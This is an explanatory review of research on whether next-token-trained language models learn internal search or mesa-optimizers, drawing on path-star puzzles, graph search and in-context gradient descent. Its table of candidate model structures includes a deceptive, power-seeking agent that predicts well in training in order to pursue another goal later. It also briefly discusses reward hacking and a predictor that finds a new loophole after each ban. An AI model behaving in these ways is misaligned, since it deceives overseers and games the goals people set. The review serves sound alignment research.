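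Gradient descent changes a network in small steps that each lower the loss, so it can reach a search only if the loss falls almost steadily along the way. That may not happen, because a search may be useless until the network can generate candidates, score them and compare the scores. The function f(x) = x² leaves out this obstacle, because under it the first small amount of search takes almost no training bits. Suppose instead that the first working version used 90 of the 100 training bits. With N = 10, the best network with a search would reach about 3.2 bits per situation, well below the 10 available from tuning alone. With N = 1,000, the search would still do better, at 3.2 bits against 0.1, but gradient descent might never find it because the loss would not improve along the way.

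A predictor could learn to search in steps, starting with easier cases. Looking one move ahead helps to predict some chess moves, and looking two moves ahead helps with more. Whether small changes can take a network from one-move to two-move search depends on its design. A recurrent network applies the same parameters repeatedly, so it may only need to repeat its one-move routine. A transformer would have to learn the routine again in a later layer.

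A predictor is more likely to learn to search if it has memory, because saving intermediate results gives it more time to finish a long computation. A transformer has some memory of this kind, since the vectors it computes at earlier positions remain available at later ones. It could also write notes to itself in its output. But under teacher forcing, the model predicts each token from existing text rather than from its own output, so next-token training gives it no practice at writing notes useful to itself, except by imitating people who showed their working.

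Penalties on run time discourage search, because a network that has to answer quickly does better if good responses were worked out and stored during training. Hubinger and colleagues conjecture that the smallest Boolean circuit (a network of simple logic gates) that solves a problem, or the one with the fewest steps in sequence, is never a mesa-optimizer. Transformer training sets a fixed time limit instead of a penalty, since using all the layers is penalized no more than using half of them. But every computation that helps the next prediction has to fit within that limit, so a search would compete with the others for room.

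Evolution selects DNA, which builds the brain only indirectly, and this added to the pressure for compact brains. Gradient descent adjusts each of a network's parameters directly, so it lacks this added pressure toward compact, general procedures. The remaining condition on the list is the presence of people, which may be the most important one for text prediction.

### Predicting text can be harder than writing it

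People often act as optimizers, so a system that has to reason about people has to reason about optimizers. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that to predict what people will do, a system might have to run something like human judgment, including motives that favor one choice over another.

A text predictor trained on recorded chess games is scored on how well it predicts each move, not on whether it wins. But strong players choose their moves by looking several moves ahead, so a predictor that could repeat their calculation would give the true move a higher probability. Training would then favor looking ahead only because the players who produced the data did so.

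*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) argues that a model trained on human text can become more capable than the people who wrote it, because predicting a text can be harder than producing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. The writer of the row "3233, 53, 61" only had to multiply 53 by 61, but a predictor sees 3233 first and has to factor it. If it can't, and treats all 21 two-digit primes as equally likely, its loss on the first factor is 4.4 bits. A predictor that can factor has no loss there. Trying one divisor after another until one fits is a search, so training on this page, at least, rewards internal search.

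Ordinary text can also be harder to predict than to write. The author of a scientific paper's results section only has to report what an experiment found, but a model has to predict it. News stories describe events that nobody could have foreseen. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* makes the same point with doctors' case notes. People also spend hours on text that a model has to predict with one forward pass per token. Predicting people's mistakes doesn't require being prone to them, just as an actress can accurately portray someone's mistakes without being prone to them herself.

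The examples are good evidence that training keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human ability, but weaker evidence about what the trained network is. One review published beneath Yudkowsky's post points out that the title makes a claim about the models, while the argument only covers their training task. Other readers disputed the post's statement that this task is harder than being a human. Yudkowsky accepted a modest reading of that statement, under which nearly any task, including chess and calculating digits of pi, is also harder than being a human.

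How hard a task is to do perfectly is also a poor guide to what training will produce short of perfection. Suppose you are playing rock, paper, scissors and see your opponent's move in advance, but in encrypted form. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, which is harder than many famous problems in mathematics. Yet a trained player that wins a third of its games has learned nothing about codes. Similarly, a text predictor could become very useful without learning to factor large numbers, because most of the available improvement doesn't require it.

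### Planning in the network or planning in the text

One reply to Yudkowsky's post accepted that a sufficiently good predictor would become smarter than the people it predicts and would think in ways unlike theirs. It also raised a question that the training score doesn't settle, which is whether a model would do its most useful thinking *in order to* predict what a person would say or *by* predicting it.

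One can test how much of a model's forecasting ability comes from copying human reasoning by asking for a forecast in two ways. In the first, the model directly predicts how a news story will turn out. In the second, it predicts the words of a person reasoning step by step about the outcome, and one reads the forecast from the end of that reasoning. If the written reasoning gives better forecasts, then much of the model's ability comes from copying steps that people take, which lead the model to correct conclusions for the same reason they lead people to them. The direct forecast could be better in some respects, because a model picks up a lot of unspoken knowledge from reading millions of news stories. According to the reply, copied reasoning should matter most at the abilities models will have for some time, and thinking done in order to predict should take over only in the limit.

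How the model gained the ability affects where a search would take place. If it learned by copying written steps, it can compare options in its output by writing down a plan, then its likely result, then a better plan. Each forward pass then has little searching to do, and anyone can read the comparison. If the model learned to think because thinking improved its predictions, the comparison happens inside the network and may never appear in the text. Most of Yudkowsky's examples are of the second kind. The page with the primes, for instance, contains no working for the model to copy.

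The Astral Codex Ten post *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares language models with the human brain. According to the theory of predictive coding, the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input and correcting itself when it is wrong. Human brains plan, so if the theory is right, learning by prediction doesn't rule planning out. But evolution selected brains for the behavior they produced, and people feel hunger and pain when things go badly. The comparison therefore can't show whether prediction would produce a planner without those pressures.

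### Looking ahead for a rhyme

A 2020 forum post used a poem about cheese to argue that a predictor might learn to search internally. The poem's third line begins "Cheddar is", and the poet's next word was "marigold", which rhymes with "too old" at the end of the following line. "Orange" is the more obvious next word, but hardly anything rhymes with it.

A program can avoid the dead end with beam search, which extends several candidate continuations at once, multiplies the word probabilities along each, keeps the few with the highest products and repeats. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model first gives "orange" a probability of 0.60 and "marigold" 0.02, but a natural rhyme follows "orange" in only 1 of 1,000 continuations and "marigold" in 1 of 5. Multiplying gives 0.0006 for "orange" and 0.004 for "marigold", so after looking ahead the model should rate "marigold" nearly seven times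 as likely. Because the true word was "marigold", training would move the network toward whatever internal computation gives that answer. The 2020 post argued that a network could learn to do something like beam search itself. Beam search needs relatively few steps in sequence, and attention already picks out the items that score highest and passes them to the next layer.

The worry was that the network might then use its search on other tasks. Training on a collection of chess problems, for instance, would reward it for finding sequences of moves that win for Black against the best defense. A general ability to look ahead might help with both rhymes and chess, and then with problems nobody intended it to solve.

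Some readers objected that a perfect next-word predictor can't gain from looking ahead, because its probabilities already account for everything that might follow. That is true, but real networks are never perfect, and looking ahead might improve their predictions. Another objection is that text, like the weather, is hard to predict far ahead. Writers usually mean to tell readers something they couldn't have guessed, so even an excellent predictor's guesses go wrong after a few words, and a search based on them would be of little use. This seems right for most prose, but less so for chess records and rhyming verse, where the rules restrict what can come later.

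A commenter thought that language models very often look ahead without anything like beam search, by using concepts that span many words, such as the rhythm of a sentence, the idea it is expressing or an idiom it is in the middle of. Even choosing between "a" and "an" requires some expectation about the next word. The post's author replied that this sounded like learned heuristics, which are less worrying because they are harder to reuse for planning in unfamiliar areas. For example, a network could handle the cheese poem with a stored fact that poets avoid ending lines on "orange".

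The commenter then described something in between, in which the network might consider several directions the text could take, all in parallel, and favor those that fit best. Both thought the label mattered little and that the important question was whether this ability would carry over to other kinds of problem. The commenter expected that it would, because knowledge of almost any subject helps in predicting text. If so, text about engineering would already have trained the network to consider several repairs for an oil leak and prefer the one most likely to work, so it would not need to transfer a search from poems to engineering. This is a plausible way to learn to compare actions by their results. But it depends on the text favoring good repairs over common ones, and common repairs may not be good when people often write down bad advice.

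### Nine things a predictor might be

There are many possibilities besides heuristics and search, the two discussed so far. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) list nine structures that might underlie a capable language model's behavior and ask which could persist as models improve.

| Candidate | How it would produce its output | Kept for highly capable models? |
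|---|---|---|
| An agent minimizing its prediction loss | Chooses the output with the lowest loss on what it expects the training set to contain | Yes |
| An agent maximizing long-run accuracy | Chooses outputs that make its predictions more accurate over a long period, even if some get worse now | Yes |
| A deceptive agent seeking power | Predicts well in training because that helps it reach another goal later | Yes |
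| A general inductor | Weighs all computable processes that could have produced its data and predicts what they would produce next | Yes |
| A predictive model of the world | Works out what a fixed physical source, such as certain websites in certain years, would show next | Yes |
| A loose collection of heuristics | Applies many learned shortcuts | No |
| A model of token transitions | Uses regularities in which tokens follow which | No |
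| A simulator of individual people | Picks a person from a repertoire and imitates them | No |
| An agent pursuing a proxy | Optimizes a stand-in for prediction, such as correct grammar | No |

The paper rejects the hypothesis that the model becomes a grammar-seeking agent, because pursuing a stand-in for prediction eventually gives worse predictions than pursuing prediction itself. It also rejects the hypotheses that the model learns only token transitions or only individual people, because what someone writes depends on their surroundings. For example, a reporter's next sentence depends on what happened that day as well as on the reporter's character. The paper doesn't predict that the model will simulate the whole world, since extra detail brings diminishing returns. It predicts that the model will represent a writer's immediate environment in more detail than distant events.

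*Conditioning Predictive Models* rejects the view that a predictor is a collection of heuristics in a single clause, which says that predicting agents like humans "should require some degree of optimization". A footnote elsewhere in the paper adds that the heuristics view must at least account for induction heads, which are attention components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. But an induction head doesn't compare candidates by outcome, so it fits the heuristics view. The case against that view therefore rests on the clause about optimization, which applies only to strong models because the paper sets aside every structure that couldn't perform well enough to handle other cognitive tasks at or above human level. A model below that level could still be a collection of heuristics, and one above it could use optimization for some predictions and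 heuristics for most.

Optimization in the authors' sense also covers much more than ranking outputs by their consequences. Of the five structures they keep, the general inductor and the predictive model output what they predict. The loss-minimizing agent chooses among outputs, but it scores them against the text it predicts, not by their effects on the world. Only the agent that maximizes long-run accuracy and the deceptive agent choose outputs for their effects on the world. So the argument that predicting people requires optimization narrows the list without showing that a predictor would choose its own outputs by their consequences.

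### Is a model of a planner a planner?

Suppose a woman drives to work every morning by the fastest road. A neighbor who has watched her for a year can predict each turn from memory, without comparing routes. If a bridge on her route closes, he can predict her new route only by working out which of the open roads is fastest. To do this, he plans the trip as she would, using her destination and her dislike of traffic lights, although he has no wish to go to her office himself.

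Predicting a planner doesn't take planning in familiar cases, where the planner's past choices are a good enough guide, but it often does in new ones. Yudkowsky points out that you don't have to behave like flint to predict how a piece of flint will chip. A planner's choices, however, depend on a calculation, and repeating the calculation is sometimes the only way to get the result. How much planning a text predictor needs depends on how often its text involves new cases like the closed bridge.

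A predictor can also infer a writer's plan from the text as it unfolds, so it gains less from working the plan out beforehand. Suppose a writer picks one of eight equally likely plans and carries it out over 200 tokens, the first of which gives the plan away. A predictor that can't reproduce the choice has a loss of 3 bits on the first token. It has no extra loss afterward, because teacher forcing supplies the true first token. If the loss on each of the other 199 tokens is about 1 bit whatever the predictor does, planning could remove at most 3 bits out of 202, or about 1.5%. Gradient descent would usually find larger reductions elsewhere first. But as a model improves at everything else, the loss that only planning can remove makes up a growing share of what is left, which is one reason to expect the argument for learned search to apply more to stronger models.

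A predictor's planning can serve the goals of the person it is predicting rather than goals of its own. If a model works out a chess player's best move in order to predict it, it scores board positions by what that player wants. If the text says that the player is a beginner, a good predictor gives more probability to blunders, whereas a program that plans to win for itself would keep looking for the best move. *Conditioning Predictive Models* therefore expects that pure predictors would never take an action such as turning the world into a supercomputer to improve their predictions, "unless they are predicting an agent that would do that". It does expect capable predictors to contain the machinery for long-term optimization, because people plan over the long term, but it expects that by default they would use it only to predict the next token.

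The clinic's waiting list shows why the exception matters in practice. The earlier predictor gave the uncounted list a probability of 0.02 and had no model of why people recommend it, so banning the list did not lead it to a new trick. A better predictor might model some of the advisers who suggest the uncounted list as caring only about the number. It would then predict that they respond to the ban with another trick, such as turning away new referrals. About 2 in 100 of its answers would seek loopholes, with a new loophole after every ban.

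In those answers, a search by consequences does shape the output, and a manager who followed the advice would harm patients just as much as if the model itself had aimed for a short list. But if the request describes an adviser who cares about treating patients, the same predictor recommends extra sessions instead of tricks. A system that itself aimed for the lowest number would keep looking for tricks, whichever adviser the request described.

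## Why might it settle for heuristics instead?

Predicting what a planner will do sometimes requires planning, but gradient descent makes whatever small changes lower the loss, and these often add up to a shortcut. Researchers have tested this on small puzzles with a known best method. With standard next-token training, transformers often failed to learn a simple search that their architecture could carry out. Some learned it after modest changes to the data or the training objective.

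### Direct and amortized optimization

Suppose a chess player can capture an undefended knight, but doing so lets the opponent force checkmate two moves later. A program that searches tries each legal move and each reply, then scores the resulting positions. It finds the checkmate and doesn't capture the knight. With about 30 legal moves per turn, it has to check about 900 positions after one move by each side and about 810,000 after two.

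A network trained on millions of recorded positions and moves could instead output a move after a fixed amount of computation. If undefended pieces were usually worth taking in the training games, the network will probably take the knight, unless it has learned to recognize this kind of trap.

The researcher Beren Millidge calls the program's method direct optimization and the network's method amortized optimization. Amortizing a cost means spreading it over time, and training similarly spreads the computation needed to find good moves over every later game.

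If the rules changed so that a player wins by losing all their pieces, the searching program would play for the new goal as soon as a programmer changed its scoring rule. The network would keep taking knights until somebody retrained it. In the same way, the clinic's consequence-ranker found a new trick after every ban because it scored the remaining plans again. An amortized system can have bad habits too, especially if its training examples came from a search for a bad goal, but it has no general way to find new tricks in situations unlike its training.

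Search and heuristics lie on a spectrum and work well together. DeepMind's AlphaZero used a network to suggest moves and evaluate positions, ran a tree search guided by the network, then trained the network to predict the search's choices. Each round turned some of the search into heuristics, which made the next search stronger. A heuristic can also include a little search, such as checking whether the opponent can recapture. Hudson similarly argued that search and heuristics are not opposites. For a text predictor, it is more useful to ask how much its output depends on comparing options at the time, and whether it can still compare them in unfamiliar cases.

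### What favors shortcuts in training

A transformer's fixed number of layers limits how far it can search in one pass, and this also affects which method it learns. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025), researchers trained a simplified one-layer transformer to tell which of eight points in a network were connected. One layer can follow a chain of at most three links. When the longest chain it needed in training was three links, the model learned to follow links. When some training graphs needed four, it began to rely on a heuristic for the cases it couldn't finish. When none needed more than two, it struggled to learn to follow links at all.

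So the training data had to include problems at the limit of what the model could do, but few beyond it. Ordinary text isn't selected that way. It contains many things that no network could work out in one pass, such as the factors of a large number. A predictor lowers its loss on these by guessing well.

Shortcuts can also generalize to new cases, because new cases share features with old ones. A chess network that has learned the dangers of an exposed king and of a pinned piece can respond sensibly to a position that has both, even if that combination is new to it. This leaves less for a search to improve. It also means that good results on new problems are weak evidence of search.

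The third obstacle is that a partly learned search procedure may not lower the loss. Bachmann and Nagarajan's path puzzle, from the first section, is an example.

### The path-star puzzle

Bachmann and Nagarajan call the puzzle's graph a path-star, because its separate paths, or arms, all run outward from the start node. The prompt lists the links in random order, then the start node and a goal node at the end of one arm. For example:

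- Links: 52→7, 18→9, 52→4, 31→60, 4→18, 7→31
- Start: 52
- Goal: 9
- Answer: 52, 4, 18, 9

Trying both arms solves this, but working backward is easier. Only 18 leads to 9, only 4 leads to 18, and 4 is next to the start.

The model can predict "18" and "9" with the Clever Hans cheat, which is to look up the link from the true previous node. The goal matters only for predicting "4", the first step.

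Bachmann and Nagarajan trained models on 200,000 graphs of a single shape, with node names drawn at random from 100 numbers, then tested them on new graphs of the same shape. They trained a small transformer and a Mamba model from scratch, and also used GPT-2 Large, a 36-layer transformer pretrained on text. In nearly every case, the models fit the training examples but did no better on new graphs than picking an arm at random. The table gives the percentage of paths that GPT-2 Large got entirely correct.

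| Arms | Nodes per path | Random choice of arm | Standard training | Training without the true earlier tokens | Training on the reversed path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 50 | 48.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 | 20 | 50 | 49.2 | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 19.4 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 10.3 | 97.8 | 99.8 |
| 20 | 5 | 5 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 99.9 |

To check that the models were using the shortcut, the researchers gave them a randomly chosen first step. On all but the 20-arm graphs, the models followed that step's arm to its end at least 95% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal.

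GPT-2 Large also did no better than chance when trained on the first step alone, with the rest of the path removed, so the shortcut did not make the first step itself harder. Instead, it removed the training signal from the other steps. A model that had to work out the whole path from the graph would have received a separate signal for each node, and so could have learned the backward method one link at a time.

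When only the first step is left to learn, getting part of the method right does not lower the loss. Suppose the backward method takes five operations in sequence, and the network could learn any of ten operations at each stage. Only one of the 100,000 possible combinations gives the right answer. If four operations are correct and one is wrong, the network ends up at an arbitrary node, so its loss is no lower than if all five were wrong. Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge that this argument weakens if the network is inclined to use the same operation at every stage, as the path puzzle requires, because there are then only ten possibilities to try.

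The table's last columns show two changes that remove the problem. In the first, the model sees placeholder tokens instead of the true earlier steps, so it can't use the shortcut. GPT-2 Large then learned the last nodes of the path first, which suggests it was working backward from the goal. But models trained from scratch this way almost always failed to learn even the training examples. In the second, the model writes the path from goal to start, so each step takes a single lookup. All three models then solved nearly every graph shape.

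Bachmann and Nagarajan attribute the failure to the training objective rather than the transformer, since Mamba failed in the same way and both designs could learn the reversed task. They suggest that a model trained on stories with a hidden double agent might similarly learn to explain the twist from the earlier pages, but not to plan it before writing them. They did not test this, and they say it is unclear whether the failure extends to ordinary text.

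### Making the puzzle learnable

Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, disputes the case against next-token training. The experiments used small eight-layer transformers and up to 100 million freshly generated graphs, which rules out memorizing a fixed set. Standard training still failed, even on graphs with nine nodes. But several small changes to the task or the data made it learnable on small graphs:

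- hiding or replacing some of the true earlier steps during training
- choosing the goal from anywhere along the arm, instead of always using its end
- mixing arms of different lengths
- training on branching trees and testing on path-stars

In Frydenlund's account, all of these changes give the model easier versions of the same problem. If the goal is sometimes two links from the start, a network that can trace two links back gets some answers right. It can then extend the method to three links, and so on. A partial search now lowers the loss, which it could not do in the original task. Some of these versions still allowed the shortcut, so preventing it was not necessary.

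Frydenlund also questions whether the puzzle tests planning. In one experiment, the model first had to write notes pairing each arm's first node with its last. It learned to list one end of each arm in order but usually could not give the other end, and only 4 of 80 runs solved the task. Following an arm from end to end involves no choice, so the difficulty seems to be in tracing a chain of links rather than in comparing the arms.

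The network's design matters to some extent. Because each position can read only earlier ones, the model needs different procedures depending on whether the link 4→18 comes before or after 18→9 in the prompt. When Frydenlund listed each arm's links in order, with the arms still interleaved, standard training was often enough. An earlier analysis, *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), found that transformers whose positions can read in both directions could solve small versions of the puzzle.

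These results show that next-token training can produce the required computation, but not that it does so easily. All of Frydenlund's methods stopped working as the arms became longer or more numerous. Varying the goal succeeded in only 3 of 20 runs under settings close to the original ones, with a fixed set of training graphs and 100 possible node names. Frydenlund also warns against treating graph puzzles as a stand-in for search in natural language, because node numbers have no meaning that could help the model connect them.

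### Learning to search when shortcuts fail

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov et al., 2024) uses more varied graphs, in which paths can branch and rejoin. The model gets a list of one-way links, a start and a goal, and has to name the next node on a path to the goal. A problem's lookahead is the number of steps the model must look ahead to be sure of the right answer.

In graphs generated by a simple random process, the lookahead is nearly always one or two, and longer lookaheads are exponentially rarer. A model trained on such graphs did badly on longer lookaheads, including some it had been trained on. The researchers then built a balanced training set, in which every lookahead was equally common and the known shortcuts didn't help. After training on 883 million of these examples, a tiny six-layer transformer solved almost every test graph of up to 41 nodes. Results were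 similar when each link was an English sentence like "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus."

To work out how the network did this, the researchers changed its attention weights one at a time, recorded which changes affected the answer, and traced what information each important weight moved. Each node's vector stored a set of nodes that could be reached from it. If node 1's set included node 3 and node 3's set included node 5, the next layer could add node 5 to node 1's set. Because whole sets merge, the distance covered can double with each layer, so six layers could in theory cover 64 steps. The researchers found this procedure in almost all the examples they examined, but not in an untrained network.

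This is an unusual kind of internal search. The network works out what every node can reach at once, then uses the result to pick the next step. It did not learn a fully general method. A model trained on lookaheads up to 12 could also handle 13 and 14, but nothing longer. It had more layers than it needed, so training never pushed it to merge the largest possible sets of reachable nodes.

Even with balanced data, the share of models that learned the task fell almost to zero as the graphs grew. The researchers measured this by training 14 copies of an eight-layer model for each maximum graph size. Making the model larger didn't help. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, bigger models got stuck at the same poor solution sooner, but the amount of training they needed to get past it had no clear relation to their size.

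When allowed to write out intermediate steps, the model could learn the task with only three or four layers, whatever the size of the graph, but larger graphs were still harder to learn. The paper leaves open whether much larger models would do better.

Ordinary text probably resembles the simple random graphs more than the balanced ones, since most words can be predicted from a little nearby context and long chains of inference are rare. But a large training set still contains many of them, and Frydenlund's results suggest that training on problems of all lengths helps a model learn the long ones.

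### Training that looks further ahead

Two recent methods change the training score so that it rewards looking further ahead.

Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, add a second prediction task. They train a small extra network to predict the transformer's final vector at the next position from its final vector at the current position and the true next token. They also train the transformer to make its vectors easier to predict this way. The next vector determines the probabilities for the token after next, so the current vector has to carry information about tokens beyond the next one. The extra network can be removed after training.

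On path-star graphs, with the original 200,000 examples and 100 node names, this method solved close to 100% for all three shapes tested, the largest of which had seven arms. It also helped with Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 90, 8, 20 and 50 make 24 if one computes 90 × 8 = 720, 50 − 20 = 30 and 720 ÷ 30 = 24. Models trained the standard way solved 33.1% of new puzzles, and those trained with the new method solved up to 58.7%. Training a model to predict eight further tokens directly gave 57.3%, so most of the gain came from training models to look further ahead, by either method. Most of the models' mistakes were in the last equation, where a model that had started badly would write a false equation that ended on the target number.

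The method helped much less with ordinary language. In models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens of web text, it raised average accuracy on a set of multiple-choice tests from 58.82% to 59.21%, but made next-token prediction on the same kind of text slightly worse. This fits the idea that looking far ahead does little to improve the average prediction on ordinary text, although multiple-choice tests are a poor measure of planning.

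*Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) also gives the model extra computation. At selected points, the model feeds its final vector back in as input several times before it writes the next token. Training scores these vectors on how well they predict later tokens, and the model can use them to revise its next choice. In a small Sudoku, for example, the first empty cell might allow 1 or 3 while a later cell allows only 3, so the first cell must be 1.

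| Task | Standard training (%) | Extra computation only (%) | Extra computation trained to look ahead (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 Sudoku | 78.0 | 86.0 | 93.5 |
| 9×9 Sudoku | 12.5 | 12.5 | 35.5 |
| ProsQA, a logic test | 80.5 | 82.5 | 91.8 |
| Mazes | 18.5 | 19.5 | 21.5 |

On the full Sudoku, extra computation was not enough, and all the improvement came from training the model to look ahead. But such training doesn't produce a general planner, as the maze result shows. Both methods are also consequence-blind, because they score the model on text that already exists.

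### Arithmetic, Othello and taxi routes

The graph puzzles test whether training produces a search, and other studies have examined what networks learn instead. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin and colleagues (2024) used causal interventions to find the parts of several language models that do simple arithmetic. They found a small set of neurons that each respond to a simple pattern, such as one of the numbers being in a certain range, and raise the probability of the answers that fit it. No single neuron computes the answer, but their combined effects usually favor the right one. They called this a "bag of heuristics", as distinct from both a general algorithm and memorized answers.

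This is good evidence that a model can be accurate without learning the compact method taught in schools. It is weaker evidence about search, since adding two numbers doesn't require comparing candidates by their outcomes. At most, it shows that gradient descent can find many partial rules even when a short general procedure exists, which weakens the argument that a preference for simplicity will lead to search.

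A 2024 forum post, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, reached a similar conclusion about a network trained to predict legal moves in Othello. The network computed the state of the board with many separate rules, each about a small part of it, instead of one compact rule for updating the board. It still had a world model, because earlier work had read the board from the network's activations and changed its moves by altering them. The heuristics did not replace a search, because one can list the legal moves in a position without looking ahead.

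Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested for world models by adapting trained models to small new tasks and observing how they generalized. The new tasks depended on the same underlying rules as the original prediction task, such as the laws of planetary motion. Models that were excellent at the original task often failed to generalize as those rules would suggest.

Teoh and colleagues trained a standard transformer on 91 million random taxi routes through Manhattan, using data from an earlier study. The model's top choice was a legal turn 100% of the time, and 97% of its routes between new pairs of places were valid. When the researchers replaced three-quarters of its turns with random legal detours, only 85% were valid. When two routes reached the same junction on the way to the same destination, the model continued them identically in only 65% of cases, whereas a model with the true map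 would always do so. A map reconstructed from such a model in the earlier study included streets at impossible angles and flyovers that don't exist.

With next-latent prediction, the share of valid routes after detours rose to 95% and the share of identical continuations to 71%, so even the improved model had an imperfect map. A system that ranked actions by their consequences would need to predict those consequences in unfamiliar situations, where these models did worst. But an 85% success rate after constant detours is still high, and errors in the map would make a search over it less reliable but not impossible.

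### Searching from memory

A model could have accurate knowledge of several options and still be unable to compare them internally. Alex Mallen's forum post *A quick experiment on LMs' inductive biases in performing search* tested this on GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo, two OpenAI models that newer ones have since replaced. The model sees a list of pairs such as these:

- A: (2, [3, 2, 1])
- B: (0, [2, 1, 3])
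- C: (1, [2, 3, 1])

The number in front gives a position in the list of digits, counting from zero. Pair A therefore has the value 1, B has 2 and C has 3, so the right answer is C.

Both models did best when they could write out their reasoning. When they had to answer with one letter, the order of the prompt mattered. If the instructions came first, a model could work out each value as it read the pair, and GPT-4-turbo had some success. If the instructions came last, the model had to look up all the values and compare them within the last few tokens, which neither model could do.

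Mallen suggests a reason based on the design of transformers. Within a layer, the network applies the same parameters at every position, so it can evaluate ten candidates in parallel at ten different positions. To do this at a single position, it would need ten copies of the evaluating circuit, and training would have to build each one separately. A network that spreads the work over unrelated positions avoids the copies, but has to learn how to assign candidates to positions.

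The argument is plausible, but the experiment only weakly supports it. When the instructions came last, GPT-4-turbo performed nearly as badly at looking up a single value, which requires no comparison, so it may have failed at the lookup rather than the search. Mallen ran the experiment and wrote the post in a day, and recommends repeating it with values that a model can reliably retrieve. Saparov's network also shows that parallel search is possible when each candidate has its own position in the prompt.

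Mallen tentatively concludes that the strongest search in transformers will come from reasoning written out in text. Mallen adds that models could still reward hack (exploit flaws in their training score), because training can select for that behavior without any search inside the model.

### Scale, objective or architecture?

**Scale.** Larger models did not reliably fix the problem in the experiments above. GPT-2 Large, which has three times as many layers as Bachmann and Nagarajan's small transformer, was no better at choosing an arm. Saparov and colleagues found no benefit from size on larger graphs. But these models are tiny by current standards, and none of the experiments trained a frontier-sized model on such a puzzle from the start. Scale could also help indirectly, because a larger training set contains more of the rare problems where searching improves prediction.

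Standard next-token training clearly contributes to the failures, since rewarding the model for predicting further ahead fixed several of them without changing the basic network. But Frydenlund's models still learned the path puzzle with ordinary teacher forcing once the training included easier versions, and Saparov's learned to search when trained only to predict the next step. The effects of the objective and the data are hard to separate, because what the objective rewards depends on which problems the model sees.

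A transformer's number of layers limits how much it can search in one pass, and reading only earlier tokens makes some puzzles harder to learn. Neither limitation explains why a transformer fails at a five-node path that the same transformer can solve after a different kind of training. Both matter more for problems that need many steps in sequence, and a model can partly avoid them by writing out its reasoning.

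The failures on small puzzles therefore seem to come mainly from what was rewarded during training, with architecture limiting how far a learned search can reach. Ordinary text probably includes the short, easy problems that let a search develop in stages. It also includes many problems that a network can't finish in its available layers, the kind that pushed the one-layer connectivity model toward heuristics. Nobody has measured the balance between the two in language models' training data.

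## What do the optimizers found inside transformers optimize?

Researchers have found small transformers that, after training only to predict the next item in a sequence, appear to fit a rule to the data in their context within a forward pass. These networks are the most literal examples of predictors that became mesa-optimizers, and they optimize how well the rule fits that data. Such fitting is easier to learn in stages than search is, because each small correction to the rule already improves the prediction. On the graph puzzles, a partial search didn't improve predictions, which is partly why networks failed to learn to search.

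### Sequences that a network can't memorize

Large language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt without any change to their parameters, which is called in-context learning. To find out how it arises, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences of vectors instead of text (*Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, 2023). In the simplest version, each vector is the previous one multiplied by a matrix, plus some noise. Training minimized the squared error in predicting the next vector.

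Each sequence was generated with a new random matrix, so a network can't do well by storing one matrix in its parameters. It has to work out each sequence's matrix from the vectors it has seen so far. In the 2019 model of when search is worthwhile, this makes N enormous, and learning one matrix doesn't help with the next, so the data strongly favor a learned optimizer. Of two harder versions of the task, one hid part of the system's state and the other passed the state through a nonlinear function.

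Von Oswald and colleagues hypothesized that the network builds a small model of each sequence as it reads. This model is a matrix Φ that predicts the next vector from the current one. The network improves Φ by gradient steps that reduce

L(Φ) = Σ ½ ‖sₜ₊₁ − Φsₜ‖²

where the sum runs over the steps already in the context. L is the mesa-objective. Φ exists only in the network's activations, and the network has to build it again for every sequence.

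### One gradient step by hand

Suppose the vectors are single numbers, so that Φ is a single weight w. The context contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the network must predict what goes with 3. The error to reduce is

L(w) = ½(2 − 1w)² + ½(4 − 2w)²

The gradient at w = 0 is −(1×2 + 2×4) = −10. A gradient step of size 0.2 moves w from 0 to 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the prediction for 3 is 2 × 3 = 6.

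A linear attention layer gets the same answer without explicitly computing the weight. Linear attention leaves out the softmax, so the product of query and key is the attention weight. Suppose the keys are the inputs 1 and 2, the values are the outputs 2 and 4, and the query is 3. The attention weights are 3×1 = 3 and 3×2 = 6. The weighted sum of the values is 3×2 + 6×4 = 30, and multiplying by a fixed scale of 0.2 gives 6.

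The two calculations agree because they add the same products in a different order:

0.2 × Σ (3 × xᵢ) × yᵢ = (0.2 × Σ xᵢyᵢ) × 3

The left side is attention, and the right side is the weight after one gradient step, multiplied by the query. The layer can also start from a nonzero weight by using the current errors as values and adding the correction to its earlier prediction. From w = 1, the errors are 1 and 2, so the correction is 0.2 × (3×1 + 6×2) = 3. Adding this to the earlier prediction of 3 gives 6 again.

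This calculation needs each input and its output together at one position. In a plain sequence such as 1, 2, 4, an input and its output are at neighboring positions, so an earlier layer has to copy each number to the position after it.

The step size was also chosen to suit these numbers. With the pairs (1, 2) and (3, 6), the same step of 0.2 gives a weight of 4 and a prediction of 12, twice the right answer. The exact least-squares weight is Σxᵢyᵢ / Σxᵢ², which adjusts for the size of the inputs. Von Oswald and colleagues proved that a stack of linear attention layers can approximate this division, and that more layers make the approximation better. In the first example, Σxᵢ² is 1² + 2² = 5, so the stack would turn the query 3 into roughly 3/5 = 0.6, and a last layer would multiply by 10 to get 6.

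### How closely did the trained networks match?

The strongest evidence comes from a single layer of linear attention whose input already paired each vector with the previous one. After training, its parameters had almost exactly the pattern the theory requires, and its error matched that of one gradient step. When the step size and starting matrix were also fitted, the theory reproduced the layer's outputs perfectly.

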